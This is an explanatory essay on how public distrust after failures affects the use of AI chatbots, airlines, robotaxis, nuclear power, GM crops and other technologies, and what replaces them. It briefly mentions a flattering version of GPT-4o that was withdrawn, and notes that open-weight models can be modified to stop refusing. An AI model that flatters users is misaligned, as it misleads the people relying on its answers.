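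The site exists to document what is wrong with AI, and a few forum comments can't show how common such moves are. Motives are also hard to isolate, because the people leaving Claude complained about both refusals and usage limits that ran out within an hour. Removing the safeguards would not have kept someone who left over the limits. The type of safeguard matters too. A copyright filter that blocks a cartoon hedgehog does little to make anyone safer, so a user who leaves to avoid it has not necessarily moved to a more hazardous product.

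The Grok chatbot is the obvious place to look for people who prefer fewer restrictions. In January 2026, users turned photographs of real women and children into sexual images with it and posted them on X. Regulators in several countries opened investigations, and xAI limited image generation to paying customers, then blocked more of the edits. Americans' daily use of the Grok app fell 28.2% between April and Apptopia's July report, and the app's market share fell from 10.6% in May to 8.7% in June.

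The drop came months after the scandal, when the news had faded and the product was more restricted than it had been in January, so it may not have been a delayed punishment. Some users may have left in disgust, some because Grok would no longer make the pictures they wanted, and others because they found that Claude or Gemini had become better at their work. Telling these reasons apart would require figures for the weeks around the scandal, split between people who had used the image tool and people who hadn't. In June, a fifth of the AI users Zou surveyed had still used Grok in the past month, although hardly any made it their main assistant.

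People who can't get a product they want may not look for a substitute. On March 31, 2023, the Italian data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy for about four weeks. Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023), in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, compared the hourly output of more than 8,000 programmers in Italy and other European countries on GitHub, a site where people store and share code. The Italians' output fell by about half in the first two working days of the block and then recovered.

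Over the same period, Italian use of Tor, software that conceals where a user is connecting from, rose, as did searches for virtual private networks, which do the same job. Kreitmeir and Raschky infer that people quickly got around the block. Tor and search data cover the whole country, so they can't prove that the programmers in the sample were the ones who did it, and some may simply have gone back to working without ChatGPT. In either case the Italian experience is a poor guide to distrust. The regulator distrusted ChatGPT, but its users evidently did not, and many of them would have named ChatGPT as their first choice throughout. (Employees who use AI tools that their company has forbidden are in much the same position.)

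The best clue to why people left an AI product is what happened just before they left. If use falls after a report of harm but before the company has changed anything, the likely cause is fear or disapproval. If use holds steady after the report and falls when the company adds a restriction, people are probably leaving because of the restriction. Which tasks people move elsewhere is also a clue. People who feared bad medical advice will probably move their medical questions first, while people who disliked a ban on erotic chat will move those chats and may keep using the product for everything else.

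### Open-weight models

People who want no safeguards can run an open-weight model themselves and modify it so that it stops refusing, so they don't need to find a company willing to remove the safeguards. They now lose little quality by doing this. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), Sebastian Raschka calculated from benchmark scores that the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best closed models available to the public. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind.

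Few ordinary users seem to run AI models on their own hardware. In Zou's survey, 9.7% of AI users had used DeepSeek in the past month, but only 0.6% used it as their main assistant. Even those people were probably using DeepSeek's own website or app, where the company can still filter answers, because running a leading model at home takes expensive hardware and some patience.

Open-weight models are far more popular among developers. In February 2026, before the boycott could have had much effect, the most used model on OpenRouter came from MiniMax, a Chinese company that publishes its weights, and Axios counted twelve models ahead of OpenAI's best. *State of AI*, the study of OpenRouter discussed earlier, found that open-weight models handled about a third of the text on the service by late 2025. More than half of that was role-play, for which people often want fewer restrictions. Low prices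 also attract users. People who choose OpenRouter are unusual, so these shares shouldn't be applied to the public.

An open-weight model is not always a less careful choice than a closed one. A hospital that runs one on its own computers to summarize records may lower the risk of a privacy breach, and for many tasks the answers will be about as good as a closed model's. But if something goes wrong with an open-weight model, its developer can't recall the copies people have already downloaded, whereas OpenAI was able to withdraw the flattering version of GPT-4o from everyone within days.

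App rankings, card payment records and web traffic counts don't include modified models that people run on their own computers. If someone cancels ChatGPT and switches to one of these models, in this data she will look like someone who has given up AI.

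## Does one company's failure hurt its rivals or help them?

When a company fails, its rivals gain customers from it (switching) but lose sales as people come to distrust the whole industry (spillover). Economists who study air crashes can estimate the two effects separately because airlines compete with each other on some routes but not on others.

### Separating switching from spillover

A rival that flies the same routes as a crashed airline can pick up its passengers. A rival that shares none of those routes cannot, so if it loses value after the crash, spillover is a likely reason. Bosch, Eckard and Singal (1998), in *The Competitive Impact of Air Crashes*, measured how far each rival's market overlapped with the crashed airline's, then compared that overlap with the movement of the rival's share price. In its simplest form the regression is:

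ARᵢ = α + β × Overlapᵢ + εᵢ

ARᵢ is the abnormal return of rival i, the change in its share price beyond what the overall market's movement would predict. The slope, β, is positive if airlines with more overlap do better, which indicates switching. The constant, α, is the expected abnormal return of an airline with no overlap, and a negative value indicates spillover. εᵢ covers everything else that moved that airline's shares.

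Suppose, with invented numbers, that overlap runs from 0 to 1, α is −1% and β is 4%. A rival with no shared routes loses 1% of its value, and a rival with an overlap of 0.5 gains 1%. The two effects cancel at an overlap of 0.25. If that were the average overlap, the rivals' average return would be zero, and an analyst who looked only at the average would wrongly conclude that the crash had not affected them.

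Bosch and colleagues found both switching and spillover. They studied 22 crashes, according to a table of earlier results in Spruit's 2016 master's thesis, *From Airplane Crash to Stock Price Crash*. The airlines whose planes crashed lost an average of 2.67% of their value over three trading days.

The method assumes that spillover is the same for every rival. If the airlines that share the most routes also resemble the crashed airline most closely, they may suffer more spillover, which would make the slope understate switching. The constant can also include things other than passengers' fear. Cró, Moutinho and Martins (2025), in *Stock Market Reaction to the Recurring Incidents at Boeing*, point out that investors may expect higher insurance premiums and stricter rules for the whole industry after an accident.

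Share prices react within days, but they reflect investors' guesses about future profits and can't show how many passengers left. In *Aviation Deregulation and Safety*, Moses and Savage compare two estimates for the same kind of accident. The airline's shares lost an average of $4.5 million in value, while the temporary loss of demand was worth about $40 million to an average-sized jet airline. Some of the gap may come from what the airline saved by carrying fewer people, but a half-empty plane costs nearly as much to fly as a full one, so those savings can't explain most of it. Using the share price to measure passengers' reaction would therefore have badly underestimated it.

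### What passengers did

U.S. passengers' reactions to airline crashes were small and brief. In *Market Incentives for Safe Commercial Airline Operation*, Borenstein and Zimmerman (1988) compared demand for an airline after a crash with the demand they would otherwise have expected. They found little or no effect before the government deregulated airlines in 1978, and weak signs of one afterwards. The losses after deregulation totaled 10% to 15% of one month's traffic, mostly within two months of the crash. Rivals' demand barely changed on average.

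Passengers who care about safety may still react only slightly to a crash. One crash is weak evidence of how safe an airline is, so a well-informed passenger might reasonably keep flying with it. The figures would look the same if passengers didn't know which airlines were dangerous.

Passengers in Taiwan reacted more strongly. Savage's *Competition on the Basis of Safety?* describes a study of accidents there from 1981 to 1999. The crashed airline lost about 22% of its monthly demand for two and a half months on average, while demand for other airlines fell temporarily by 5%. If the crashed airline had carried a quarter of all passengers, it would have lost 5.5 of every 100 passengers, and its rivals together would have lost another 3.75. The diversion ratio to the outside option would then be about 1.7. Some passengers may still have switched to the rivals, but a larger number of the rivals'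 own passengers stayed away.

Small airlines seem to suffer most from other companies' accidents. A study of US crashes from 1984 to 1997 found that when a large airline crashed, passengers did not switch to other large airlines, and small airlines lost passengers. When a small airline crashed, other small ones raised their fares, perhaps because they expected to gain its customers. Travelers probably knew less about the small airlines, so they had less reason to think they were safe when a crash made flying seem dangerous.

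### Large accidents and shared aircraft

The number of deaths also affects rivals' share prices. *Do airlines always suffer from crashes?* (Ho, Qiu and Tang, 2013) found that rivals' shares rose after minor accidents and fell after major ones. According to Spruit, rivals gained about 1.3% over the ten trading days after accidents with fewer than ten deaths, and lost about 1% within a day of accidents with more than a hundred. A likely explanation is that news coverage of a disaster frightens people away from flying, while a small accident draws attention only to the airline involved.

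These figures are net effects, so a gain after a small accident doesn't rule out spillover. Investors may also be wrong about what passengers will do. After the eight deadliest accidents in Borenstein and Zimmerman's data from the deregulated period, demand for other airlines may even have risen by about 1% for a month.

In early 2024, Boeing aircraft had a series of incidents that caused no deaths, beginning when a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 Max in flight. Cró and colleagues studied seven of these incidents and a critical report by accident investigators. Over the three trading days around each event, Boeing's shares fell by an average of 3.7% more than overall market movements would predict. Shares in its rivals Airbus and Embraer rose by 2.1% and 2.5%. Investors evidently thought that the problem was limited to Boeing and that its competitors would gain.

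Across 55 airlines the average effect was close to zero, but airlines whose fleets had an above-median share of Boeing aircraft lost about 1.5%, while the others gained about 1.2%. Cró and colleagues describe the losses as guilt by association. Investors may also have been worried about practical matters, since Ryanair, which flies only Boeings, had to postpone deliveries and cut planned flights. Three of the eight events fell on consecutive trading days in March, so their three-day windows all include March 8. The statistical tests allow for this overlap, but the three events still provide less evidence than three separate ones would.

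An older case shows how regulators can cause losses that look like the result of public distrust. In May 1979 an American Airlines DC-10 crashed in Chicago, killing 273 people. Shares in its manufacturer, McDonnell Douglas, fell about 10% in four days, then another 10% when the US government grounded every DC-10. Shares in other airlines that flew the plane fell about 3% on news of the grounding, while airlines without DC-10s were unaffected. The grounding lasted a few weeks, and many passengers returned to the plane when it ended. Researchers who compared the six months before and after the crash on 18 routes found no consistent sign that passengers were avoiding the DC-10.

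### Why airlines seldom advertise their safety

If passengers care about safety, a careful airline should win customers by advertising its record after a rival's crash. Savage explains that in theory this should be profitable, because two equally safe airlines compete on price until neither makes much money. If one offers more safety at a higher fare, each can charge more without losing all its customers to the other.

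Passengers can't tell most mainstream airlines apart by safety. Crashes are too rare to rank airlines by, and many have freak causes. Figures on engine failures and pilots' mistakes are hard to get and interpret, and even experts can't say exactly how much an extra hour of training improves safety. An airline that spent more on safety than its rivals would therefore have trouble convincing passengers to pay more for it.

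Advertising safety could also increase spillover. An airline that says its planes crash less often reminds people that planes crash, and some people may decide not to fly. Savage notes that airlines instead hint at safety by mentioning experienced mechanics, or by offering good service in the hope that passengers will assume the maintenance is good too.

Airlines spend more on safety than the bare minimum we might expect on this reasoning. Savage thinks one reason is that passengers can recognize a "notorious" airline even if they can't rank the respectable ones. Fear of flying, regulation and the cost of a crash also keep standards high. But notoriety may discipline the worst company without giving an average one any reason to improve.

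### Toys and diesel cars

In the airline cases, rivals usually lost or gained a few percent. Two product scandals outside aviation had far larger effects on companies that were not at fault.

In 2007 US regulators recalled many toys, nearly all from China and mostly because they contained too much lead. Freedman, Kearney and Lederman (2012), in *Product Recalls, Imperfect Information, and Spillover Effects*, count 212 recalls of toys and other children's products that year. An earlier version, Freedman, Kearney and Lederman (2009), estimates that makers' sales of the kinds of toy they had recalled were about 30% lower that Christmas. Infant and preschool toy makers that had recalled nothing also sold about 25% less than in 2005.

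The lead paint was part of the reason. Most toy makers manufactured in China, so parents could treat each recall as news about an industry practice. In a poll that October, 45% of adults said they would avoid Chinese toys and 33% said they would buy fewer toys. Shoppers may also not have known which company made which toy. Mattel, for example, sells toys under the Fisher-Price name. If parents had been judging companies, a recall of one type of toy would probably have reduced the company's sales of unrelated types more than it reduced other companies' sales, but it did not.

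The 25% drop may reflect more than fear of lead. Every toy maker was exposed to the same news, so none could serve as an unaffected comparison. Freedman and colleagues compare toys with books, whose sales were flat between 2006 and 2007, and with video games, whose sales rose about 43%. Those comparisons make a general fall in spending an unlikely explanation, but they don't rule out a shift in what people were buying for children.

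Volkswagen's fraud, which US regulators exposed in 2015, had a similar effect on other German carmakers. Volkswagen had sold diesel cars with software that reduced their emissions during official tests but not on the road. In *Firms and Collective Reputation*, Bachmann, Ehrlich and colleagues (2023) estimate that American buyers then valued other German companies' cars at $2,057 less on average. They also estimate that those companies' annual sales were 34.6% lower than they would have been without the scandal.

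An earlier version of the study estimates that BMW, Mercedes-Benz and Smart together lost 105,000 sales in the United States. Most of the loss came from damage to the reputation of German cars, and some came from buyers moving away from diesel. Customers who left Volkswagen for other German makes offset part of the loss.

Some of the distrust turned out to be deserved. In 2020 Daimler, which made Mercedes-Benz cars, agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle American claims that it had cheated on emissions tests for its diesels. A buyer who avoided a Mercedes diesel in 2016 because of Volkswagen's cheating had poor evidence but may have made the right choice. Spillover can therefore be a reasonable guess that companies with similar products and incentives have similar faults.

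### Predicting spillover in AI

Rivals seem to suffer more when they share a component (as airlines that fly Boeings did) or a label (such as "German" or "made in China") with the company that failed. They also seem to suffer more when customers have little information about individual companies, because customers who can't check each one judge it by the label.

AI companies share all of these features. Many apps run on another company's model, often without naming it, so people who hear that a model is unsafe may not know which apps to avoid. Distrusting every app built on the model is sensible if the model itself is at fault, but the other apps may be safe if the problem is one app's instructions or missing safeguards. Users also call different kinds of systems "AI", and most can't judge how safe any of them is.

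Companies that share a reputation have a reason to leave the work of protecting it to others, because each bears only part of the loss when it damages that reputation and receives only part of the gain when it improves it. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), a paper on insuring the most advanced AI, lists this among the few problems that insurers could clearly help with.

An AI version of the airline regression would replace each rival's share return with its unexpected change in use, and route overlap with the uses it would gain from switching alone, as a percentage of its previous use. In the running example, A loses 100,000 uses and B, which had 800,000, should gain 80,000, or 10%. If B grows by only 6%, spillover has probably reduced its gain by about 4 percentage points, or 32,000 uses.

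Spillover can turn a net increase in harm into a net decrease. When B was twice as hazardous as A and the outside option was harmless, the movement of users added 60 incidents. If spillover also leads people to replace 32,000 uses of B with something harmless, this prevents 64 incidents, so the total falls by 4 instead of rising by 60.

With only one rival, the calculation depends entirely on the right diversion ratio. It is better to include AI products that could not gain much from A's failure. A meeting transcription app is not a substitute for a medical chatbot, so if people suddenly use the app less after a medical scandal, users switching from the chatbot can't be hiding the effect of distrust. Because there are few big AI companies, researchers would also need to pool several failures, or compare the companies task by task, before trusting the result.

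### How people generalize from one AI's failure

Experiments suggest that people treat AI systems as a group. *Algorithmic Transference* (Longoni, Cian and Kyung, 2023) reports 13 preregistered studies with 3,724 participants. The researchers told people about a mistake by an algorithm or a human official in a public service, such as deciding who gets benefits, then asked about another algorithm or official. People generalized a failure from one algorithm to another more than from one person to another. The researchers attribute this to people seeing algorithms as more alike than humans are.

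Manoli, Pauketat and Anthis tested a related idea in *The AI Double Standard* (2024), using immoral behavior instead of mistakes. In their first experiment, with 720 people, a chatbot's bad behavior lowered opinions of chatbots in general about as much as a human assistant's lowered opinions of human assistants. In the second, with 684 people, they gave the wrongdoer a name, and people generalized from its behavior only when it was an AI.

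This only partly supports Longoni's result, since the first experiment found no special penalty for AI. Neither team measured whether people stopped using any system. Their participants also knew little about the systems except that both were AI, while someone choosing between ChatGPT and Claude knows the brands and may have used both. The cause of the distrust probably matters too. The ChatGPT boycott was about one company's conduct, while people are more likely to see a dangerous answer from a chatbot as a fault that all chatbots share.

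### Robotaxis

Self-driving taxis are a better test than chatbots in one respect, because a failure can kill someone in public view. On March 18, 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board found that the car's software had detected her 5.6 seconds before impact but never identified her as a pedestrian. Uber had set the car's built-in emergency braking to turn off when Uber's software was driving, and the employee behind the wheel was looking at a phone.

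Uber halted its tests, and Arizona's governor suspended its permission to continue there. Toyota also paused its road tests. Public fear increased, at least for a while. The motoring organization AAA found that the share of American drivers afraid to ride in a fully self-driving car rose from 63% in late 2017 to 73% in April 2018, though it had been 78% in early 2017. A driver using Tesla's Autopilot had also died in California in March 2018, so the increase can't all be due to Uber.

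Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company, began charging passengers in the Phoenix area that December. Its service was small and needed only a few willing riders, so Waymo could grow while most of the public remained afraid. Uber resumed limited testing but sold its self-driving division in 2020.

The second major failure involved Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors (GM). On October 2, 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian, threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi and fled. The robotaxi braked but still hit her. It then dragged her about 20 feet while trying to pull over, because it had not recognized that she was underneath.

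On October 24 California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's permits for driverless cars, saying the cars were unsafe and the company had misrepresented safety information. A law firm hired by Cruise later concluded that employees had tried to play regulators the full video over bad internet connections, but had not told them about the dragging. Two days after the suspension, Cruise stopped its driverless service in every city. Its chief executive resigned in November, and the company soon cut about a quarter of its staff. GM stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024, after spending more than $10 billion on it. It cited growing competition and the time and money needed to expand.

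Regulators ended Cruise's driverless service in California, the company ended it elsewhere, and GM closed the business, so riders never had the chance to show whether they would have stayed. Distrust still played a part, but it was mainly regulators' distrust of what Cruise had told them. GM may also have doubted that the brand could recover, although the reasons it gave were commercial.

The regulators, unlike many consumers, distinguished between the companies. California left Waymo's permits in place, and in March 2024 it allowed Waymo to expand its paid service to Los Angeles and the area south of San Francisco. Waymo had reported more than 10,000 public trips a week in May 2023. It reached 100,000 paid trips a week in August 2024, 250,000 in April 2025 and over 400,000 by February 2026.

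That growth doesn't prove there was no spillover. Waymo had a waiting list in San Francisco until June 2024, and almost 300,000 people had signed up. If the Cruise accident had scared some of them off, others would have taken their place and the number of trips would have been the same. The growth also came from new cities and more cars. AAA's polls are better evidence. The share of respondents who were afraid of self-driving cars was 68% in early 2023, 66% in early 2024 and 61% in early 2025, with no sign of a lasting increase after Cruise's accident.

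Waymo, the company left on the road, had a good safety record. Its researchers compared 56.7 million miles of driverless travel, up to January 2025, with estimates for human drivers in the same cities. They found that Waymo's cars had 85% fewer crashes causing serious injury or death. Waymo has an interest in the result, but its crash reports are public, so others can check them. A Cruise rider who switched to Waymo was probably safer than one who switched to an ordinary taxi with an average driver.

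Waymo has had failures of its own. In December 2025 it recalled its software after its cars repeatedly passed stopped school buses in Austin, Texas. The next month one of its cars hit a child near a school in Santa Monica, California, causing minor injuries. Federal investigators opened an inquiry, but the company continued to expand.

Tesla's robotaxis began carrying invited passengers in Austin in June 2025, with an employee in the front passenger seat. In January 2026, Tesla started removing the employee from some cars. It had reported more than a dozen crashes by early 2026. A simple comparison with Waymo's crash rate would be unreliable, because Tesla's cars have driven far fewer miles and the employees may have prevented other crashes. Tesla also kept its descriptions of the crashes out of the public federal data, so outsiders can't easily tell which were its fault. A rider who hears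 about a bad crash has little to judge it by except that it involved a robotaxi.

If Tesla has a serious accident, researchers could run something close to the airline test by comparing Waymo's service areas. In cities where Tesla has no robotaxis, Waymo has no Tesla riders to gain, so an unexpected fall in demand there would measure spillover. If demand for Waymo held up better in cities where both operate, the difference would measure switching. Researchers should count ride requests instead of completed rides, since a shortage of cars could hide a fall in demand. They should also stop counting on the day a regulator suspends any company's permit, because after that riders can no longer choose freely between companies.

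## What takes the place of a technology the public refuses

Airlines and robotaxi companies kept growing after their accidents, but distrust nearly stopped nuclear power and genetically modified (GM) crops in some countries. Whether that protected anyone depends on what people used instead, and coal or gas often replaced nuclear power.

### Nuclear power after Chernobyl

In April 1986, a reactor exploded at Chernobyl in Soviet Ukraine and spread radioactive material across much of Europe. Makarin, Qian and Wang (2024), in *The Political Economic Determinants of Nuclear Power*, compared the growth of nuclear power before and after the accident in 34 countries that have had reactors. After the accident, the average country added 0.3 to 0.7 fewer reactors a year, depending on how the economists adjusted for income and long-run trends. The drop was 0.7 to 1.2 in the 15 countries that were democracies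 in 1985, and no more than 0.3 in the others.

They then used satellite images from 2001 to 2020 to measure particle pollution over the city nearest each nuclear plant. This pollution fell when a plant opened, by about a fifth in the estimate that leaves out China. From this they calculate that one more plant saves about 816,000 years of life. They think the world would otherwise have had 389 more plants, which implies a loss of 318 million years of life since 1986.

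Makarin and colleagues warn readers not to take that figure literally. It may also be too high, because the 389 is a count of reactors, while the pollution estimate is for whole plants, which often have several reactors. If the missing plants would have had two reactors each, the loss would be about 159 million years, which is still enormous. The calculation also leaves out any meltdowns those plants might have had, because meltdowns are too rare for anyone to estimate the risk well.

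A before-and-after comparison also mixes Chernobyl's effects with those of other changes around 1986. Oil prices had halved in the months before the accident, which made nuclear power less attractive. American utilities had ordered no new reactors since 1978. IIIEE, an environmental institute at Lund University, describes research that points to a shortage of new customers. By the 1990s, most large or rich countries with fast-growing electricity demand had already built reactors, except those with plenty of fossil fuel. Scientific American's *Chernobyl Didn't Kill Nuclear Power* (2016) also treats the accident as one cause among several.

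Distrust may even have made the remaining nuclear power more dangerous. Democracies that stopped building reactors still needed electricity, so they kept old ones running past their planned retirement dates. Makarin and colleagues estimate that the slowdown in construction raised the average age of reactors in democracies by almost four years relative to reactors elsewhere. Older reactors and older designs have had more accidents. Refusing a new technology may therefore prolong the use of an older, less safe version.

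### How distrust reached the reactors

Households buy electricity from a grid and rarely choose the reactor it comes from, so a frightened customer in 1986 could not boycott a nuclear plant as she could a brand of toy. Her distrust could affect the plant only through voters, officials, judges or lenders.

Voters sometimes decided directly. In 1978, 50.5% of those voting in an Austrian referendum rejected the country's first nuclear plant, at Zwentendorf, which was already finished and never opened. Local officials could also stop a plant. A utility on Long Island, New York, spent about $6 billion on the Shoreham plant, but Suffolk County refused to take part in evacuation planning, and the plant never operated commercially. In Japan, a court in Otsu ordered two reactors at Takahama to shut down in 2016, but a higher court let them restart a year later.

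Opposition can also stop a project by making it more expensive. When regulators change safety requirements during construction, the builder has to redo work and pay interest on its loans throughout the delay. According to Makarin and colleagues, companies have abandoned 90 unfinished reactors since the 1980s, 40 of them in the United States. An earlier version of the research, *The Political Economic Effect of Chernobyl on Nuclear Energy Investment* (Qian, 2023), attributes the slowdown in democracies to longer construction delays. *The Subnational Political Economy of Power Plants* (2020) finds that nuclear plants, but not coal plants, cost more to build in US states with more pro-environmental politics. This is consistent with local opposition raising costs, although those states may have differed in other ways.

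Competitors helped turn public fear into policy. Makarin and colleagues estimate that fossil fuel companies' campaign contributions rose about 40% relative to other companies' in the 1986 election cycle. After the Chernobyl accident, members of Congress who received more of this money voted against nuclear power more often, which had not been true before. In Britain, members of Parliament sponsored by miners' unions began giving about one extra anti-nuclear speech every eight months compared with other members. They may simply have been defending their constituents' jobs, but those jobs were in coal, which was killing people through air pollution. When a scandal spreads, it helps to know whether the people promoting it sell the alternative, and how safe that alternative is.

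### Japan and Germany after Fukushima

In March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami caused three reactors to melt down at the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan. Utilities shut down the country's other reactors for inspection and struggled to get permission to restart them, and by September 2013 none was running. Japan burned more imported fuel instead, and electricity prices rose, by up to 38% in some regions.

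Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi (2020) compared regions where electricity prices rose by different amounts, largely because some had relied on nuclear power more than others. They estimate that higher prices led people to heat their homes less, causing about 1,280 extra deaths between 2011 and 2014 in 21 cities with 28% of Japan's population. The same rate across the country would mean about 4,600 deaths. They put the accident's own toll at 1,232 deaths from the evacuation and a projected 130 from radiation. For those four years, the conclusion that stopping nuclear power killed more people than the accident therefore depends on extending the result from the 21 cities to the rest of the country.

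Another difficulty is that the government was urging people to save electricity at the same time. It set different targets for different regions, and He and Tanaka (2023) used those differences to estimate the campaigns' effect in *Energy Saving May Kill*. Deaths rose, especially on extremely hot days, mainly because people used less air conditioning. The news site Context gives their estimate as 7,710 early deaths a year from 2011 to 2015. He and Tanaka attribute most of the reduction in electricity use to motives other than money. Their findings don't refute Neidell's result, which is about cold weather, but they make the effect of prices harder to isolate. They also suggest that many of the deaths came from how the government handled the shortage, since officials could have told older people to keep their air conditioners on.

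Germany's decision was more clearly political. Two weeks after the meltdowns, the anti-nuclear Greens won enough votes in Baden-Württemberg to lead a state government for the first time. That summer the national parliament voted to close every reactor by the end of 2022. In *The Private and External Costs of Germany’s Nuclear Phase-Out*, Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha (2022) trained a machine learning model on hourly data from German power plants to predict how much each plant would have produced if the closed reactors had stayed open. They found that coal plants and electricity imports replaced most of the lost output, even allowing for faster investment in renewables. They estimated the cost at €3 billion to €8 billion a year, mostly from deaths due to air pollution. A later preprint, *The cost of Germany's nuclear power phase-out, Atomausstieg*, also finds that the closures led to avoidable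 emissions, illness and deaths.

Such estimates depend on assumptions about what Germany would have done had it kept its reactors. Investors might have built fewer wind farms, for example, or closed coal plants sooner. The estimates must also be weighed against the accidents that the closures may have prevented. In 2016 Japan's government estimated that Fukushima would cost ¥21.5 trillion, about €175 billion at the time. If a German accident cost the same, avoiding it would justify the closures only if the closed reactors would otherwise have had one every 22 to 58 years. The world's reactors have had two accidents on that scale in roughly 20,000 years of combined operation, which is equivalent to one every thousand years for a group of ten reactors. Even if an accident in densely populated Germany cost five times as much, the closures would be justified only if the reactors would otherwise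 have had one at least every 290 years or so.

*Out of phase* (Deschenes, 2022) reports that 81% of Germans still supported the nuclear phase-out in a 2015 survey. It suggests that people could easily picture a nuclear accident, but nobody could trace a particular death to a particular coal plant. Opinion changed after Russia invaded Ukraine and energy prices soared. When the last three reactors closed in April 2023, 59% of Germans in a poll for the broadcaster ARD thought it was the wrong decision. But closed reactors are very hard to bring back, so a decision made while distrust is high can remain in effect after the distrust fades.

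### GM crops in Europe

European shoppers did not reject GM food at first. In 1996 two British supermarket chains began selling a clearly labeled paste made from GM tomatoes, which was cheaper than ordinary paste. They sold about 1.8 million cans in three years. But in March 1996 the British government admitted that mad cow disease had probably infected people, after years of insisting that beef was safe. That autumn the first American GM soybeans arrived, mixed with conventional ones, so shoppers could not tell which foods contained them. Eurobarometer surveys found that support for GM food fell in most EU countries between 1996 and 1999.

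Supermarkets then made the decision for their customers. Iceland, a British frozen-food chain, removed GM ingredients from its own-brand products in 1998, and its larger competitors followed in 1999. They gave up very little, because GM soy made ready meals no tastier and hardly any cheaper. A nervous minority of shoppers was therefore enough reason to remove it, and the other shoppers could no longer choose it.

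Governments also froze approvals of new GM crops. The EU authorized none between October 1998 and May 2004, and in June 1999 five countries said they would block approvals until the EU had stricter rules on labels and traceability. The EU adopted those rules in 2003. Food made from GM crops now needs a label, although accidental traces of up to 0.9% are exempt, as are meat, milk and eggs from animals that ate GM feed. Most supermarkets responded by not stocking labeled products, so we can't tell from their sales how many shoppers would refuse GM food if it were on the shelf at a lower price.

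ISAAA, a group that promotes agricultural biotechnology, counted 190 million hectares of GM crops worldwide in 2019. Only about 112,000 of those were in the EU, nearly all in Spain. Most of the planting elsewhere had not moved from Europe, since American and Brazilian farmers would have done it anyway. But Europe kept buying the harvest. It imports around 30 million tonnes of soybeans and soy meal a year, much of it GM, and feeds most of it to animals.

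Europe lost research on GM crops. According to the European Commission's research center, applications for field trials of GM crops in the EU fell 76% between 1998 and 2001. In 2012 the German chemical company BASF moved the headquarters of its plant biotechnology business to North Carolina and stopped developing GM crops intended only for European farmers, saying that too many Europeans did not accept the technology.

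There is little evidence that European distrust of GM crops prevented much harm. Scientific academies have found no evidence that approved GM foods are more dangerous to eat than conventional ones. The environmental effects vary by crop. Insect-resistant maize can need less spraying than ordinary maize, while herbicide-tolerant crops have encouraged resistant weeds. Europeans distrusted both kinds of crop, so their distrust was poorly matched to the risks.

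A new EU law distinguishes among gene-edited plants, whose DNA breeders have altered at chosen points. In 2018 the EU's highest court ruled that plants from newer techniques like these fell under the 2001 law on GM organisms. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation on plants obtained by certain new genomic techniques and their products* (2026) now exempts plants from that law if their changes could also have arisen naturally or through conventional breeding. Food from these plants will not need a GM label, but their seeds will need a separate label, and organic farmers may not use them. Plants with more complex changes and those designed to tolerate herbicides or produce insecticide stay under the old rules, and national governments can still ban farmers from growing them. The new rules will apply from July 17, 2028 (European Commission, 2026).

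EUbusiness' *New GMOs* (2026) reports critics' view that Parliament failed to protect consumers, farmers and breeders. Shoppers who distrust gene editing will find it harder to avoid. Laboratories cannot always distinguish an edited plant from a conventional one, so the simplest way to avoid edited plants will be to buy organic food.

### Thalidomide and spray cans

Refusal has also prevented serious harm. In September 1960 the drug company Richardson-Merrell asked the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to approve thalidomide, a sedative that doctors in other countries were giving to pregnant women for nausea. Frances Kelsey, the FDA's reviewer, thought the evidence of its safety was inadequate and kept asking for more, especially after reports that the drug damaged patients' nerves. In November 1961 thalidomide's German maker withdrew it because doctors had linked it to severe birth defects.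 More than 10,000 affected babies were born worldwide. The FDA knew of 17 in the United States, and most of their mothers had taken samples the company had given to doctors.

American consumers played no part in keeping thalidomide off the market. Few had heard of it until newspapers told Kelsey's story in July 1962, and many would have taken it if their doctors had prescribed it. The case is evidence for requiring proof of safety before a product goes on sale, but we can learn little from it about what distrustful customers can achieve. Kelsey herself did not know about the birth defects when she first objected, and the same caution can delay useful drugs. Critics of the stricter law that Congress passed in 1962 argued that Americans waited years longer than Europeans for beta blockers, which treat heart disease.

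The response to chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the propellant gases in most spray cans, is a better example of consumers reducing a real danger. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs could destroy the ozone layer, which shields life from ultraviolet radiation. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein writes that American consumers cut their demand for aerosol sprays by more than half. The manufacturer S. C. Johnson stopped using CFCs in its sprays in 1975, three years before the government banned most uses of CFCs in aerosols. Giving up hairspray made no measurable difference to a person's own risk of skin cancer, so many of these consumers must have been acting partly for other people's sake.

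Consumers could easily give up aerosols because a roll-on deodorant or a pump spray worked nearly as well and cost about the same. Consumers had no comparable substitute for the CFCs in their refrigerators, and governments eventually had to phase those out through an international treaty, the Montreal Protocol of 1987.

### What decides whether refusal helps

Refusing a technology reduces harm when the alternative is safer. Roll-on deodorant was safer for the ozone layer than aerosols, but coal was, by most estimates, more dangerous than nuclear power. For AI, the effect depends on whether people who refuse it consult someone like a pharmacist or guess instead. The alternative may also be an older version of the same technology, as the history of nuclear power suggests. A hospital that rejects a new diagnostic model out of distrust may keep using one it bought five years ago that misses more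 tumors.

Refusal is easier to enforce when a technology needs local permission or a large fixed site. A reactor takes years to build in one place, which gives opponents many chances to stop it. A robotaxi also needs permission, and it can hurt people only where it drives, so a city that bans robotaxis removes that danger from its own streets. A data center needs land, electricity and permits, but the people who use its models can be anywhere. A town that rejects one may avoid noise and strain on its grid without making its residents' chatbots any safer. If enough towns did the same, computing power could become scarce and AI as a whole might slow down, much as nuclear power did. That would hold back companies based on where they had planned to build, regardless of how careful they were.

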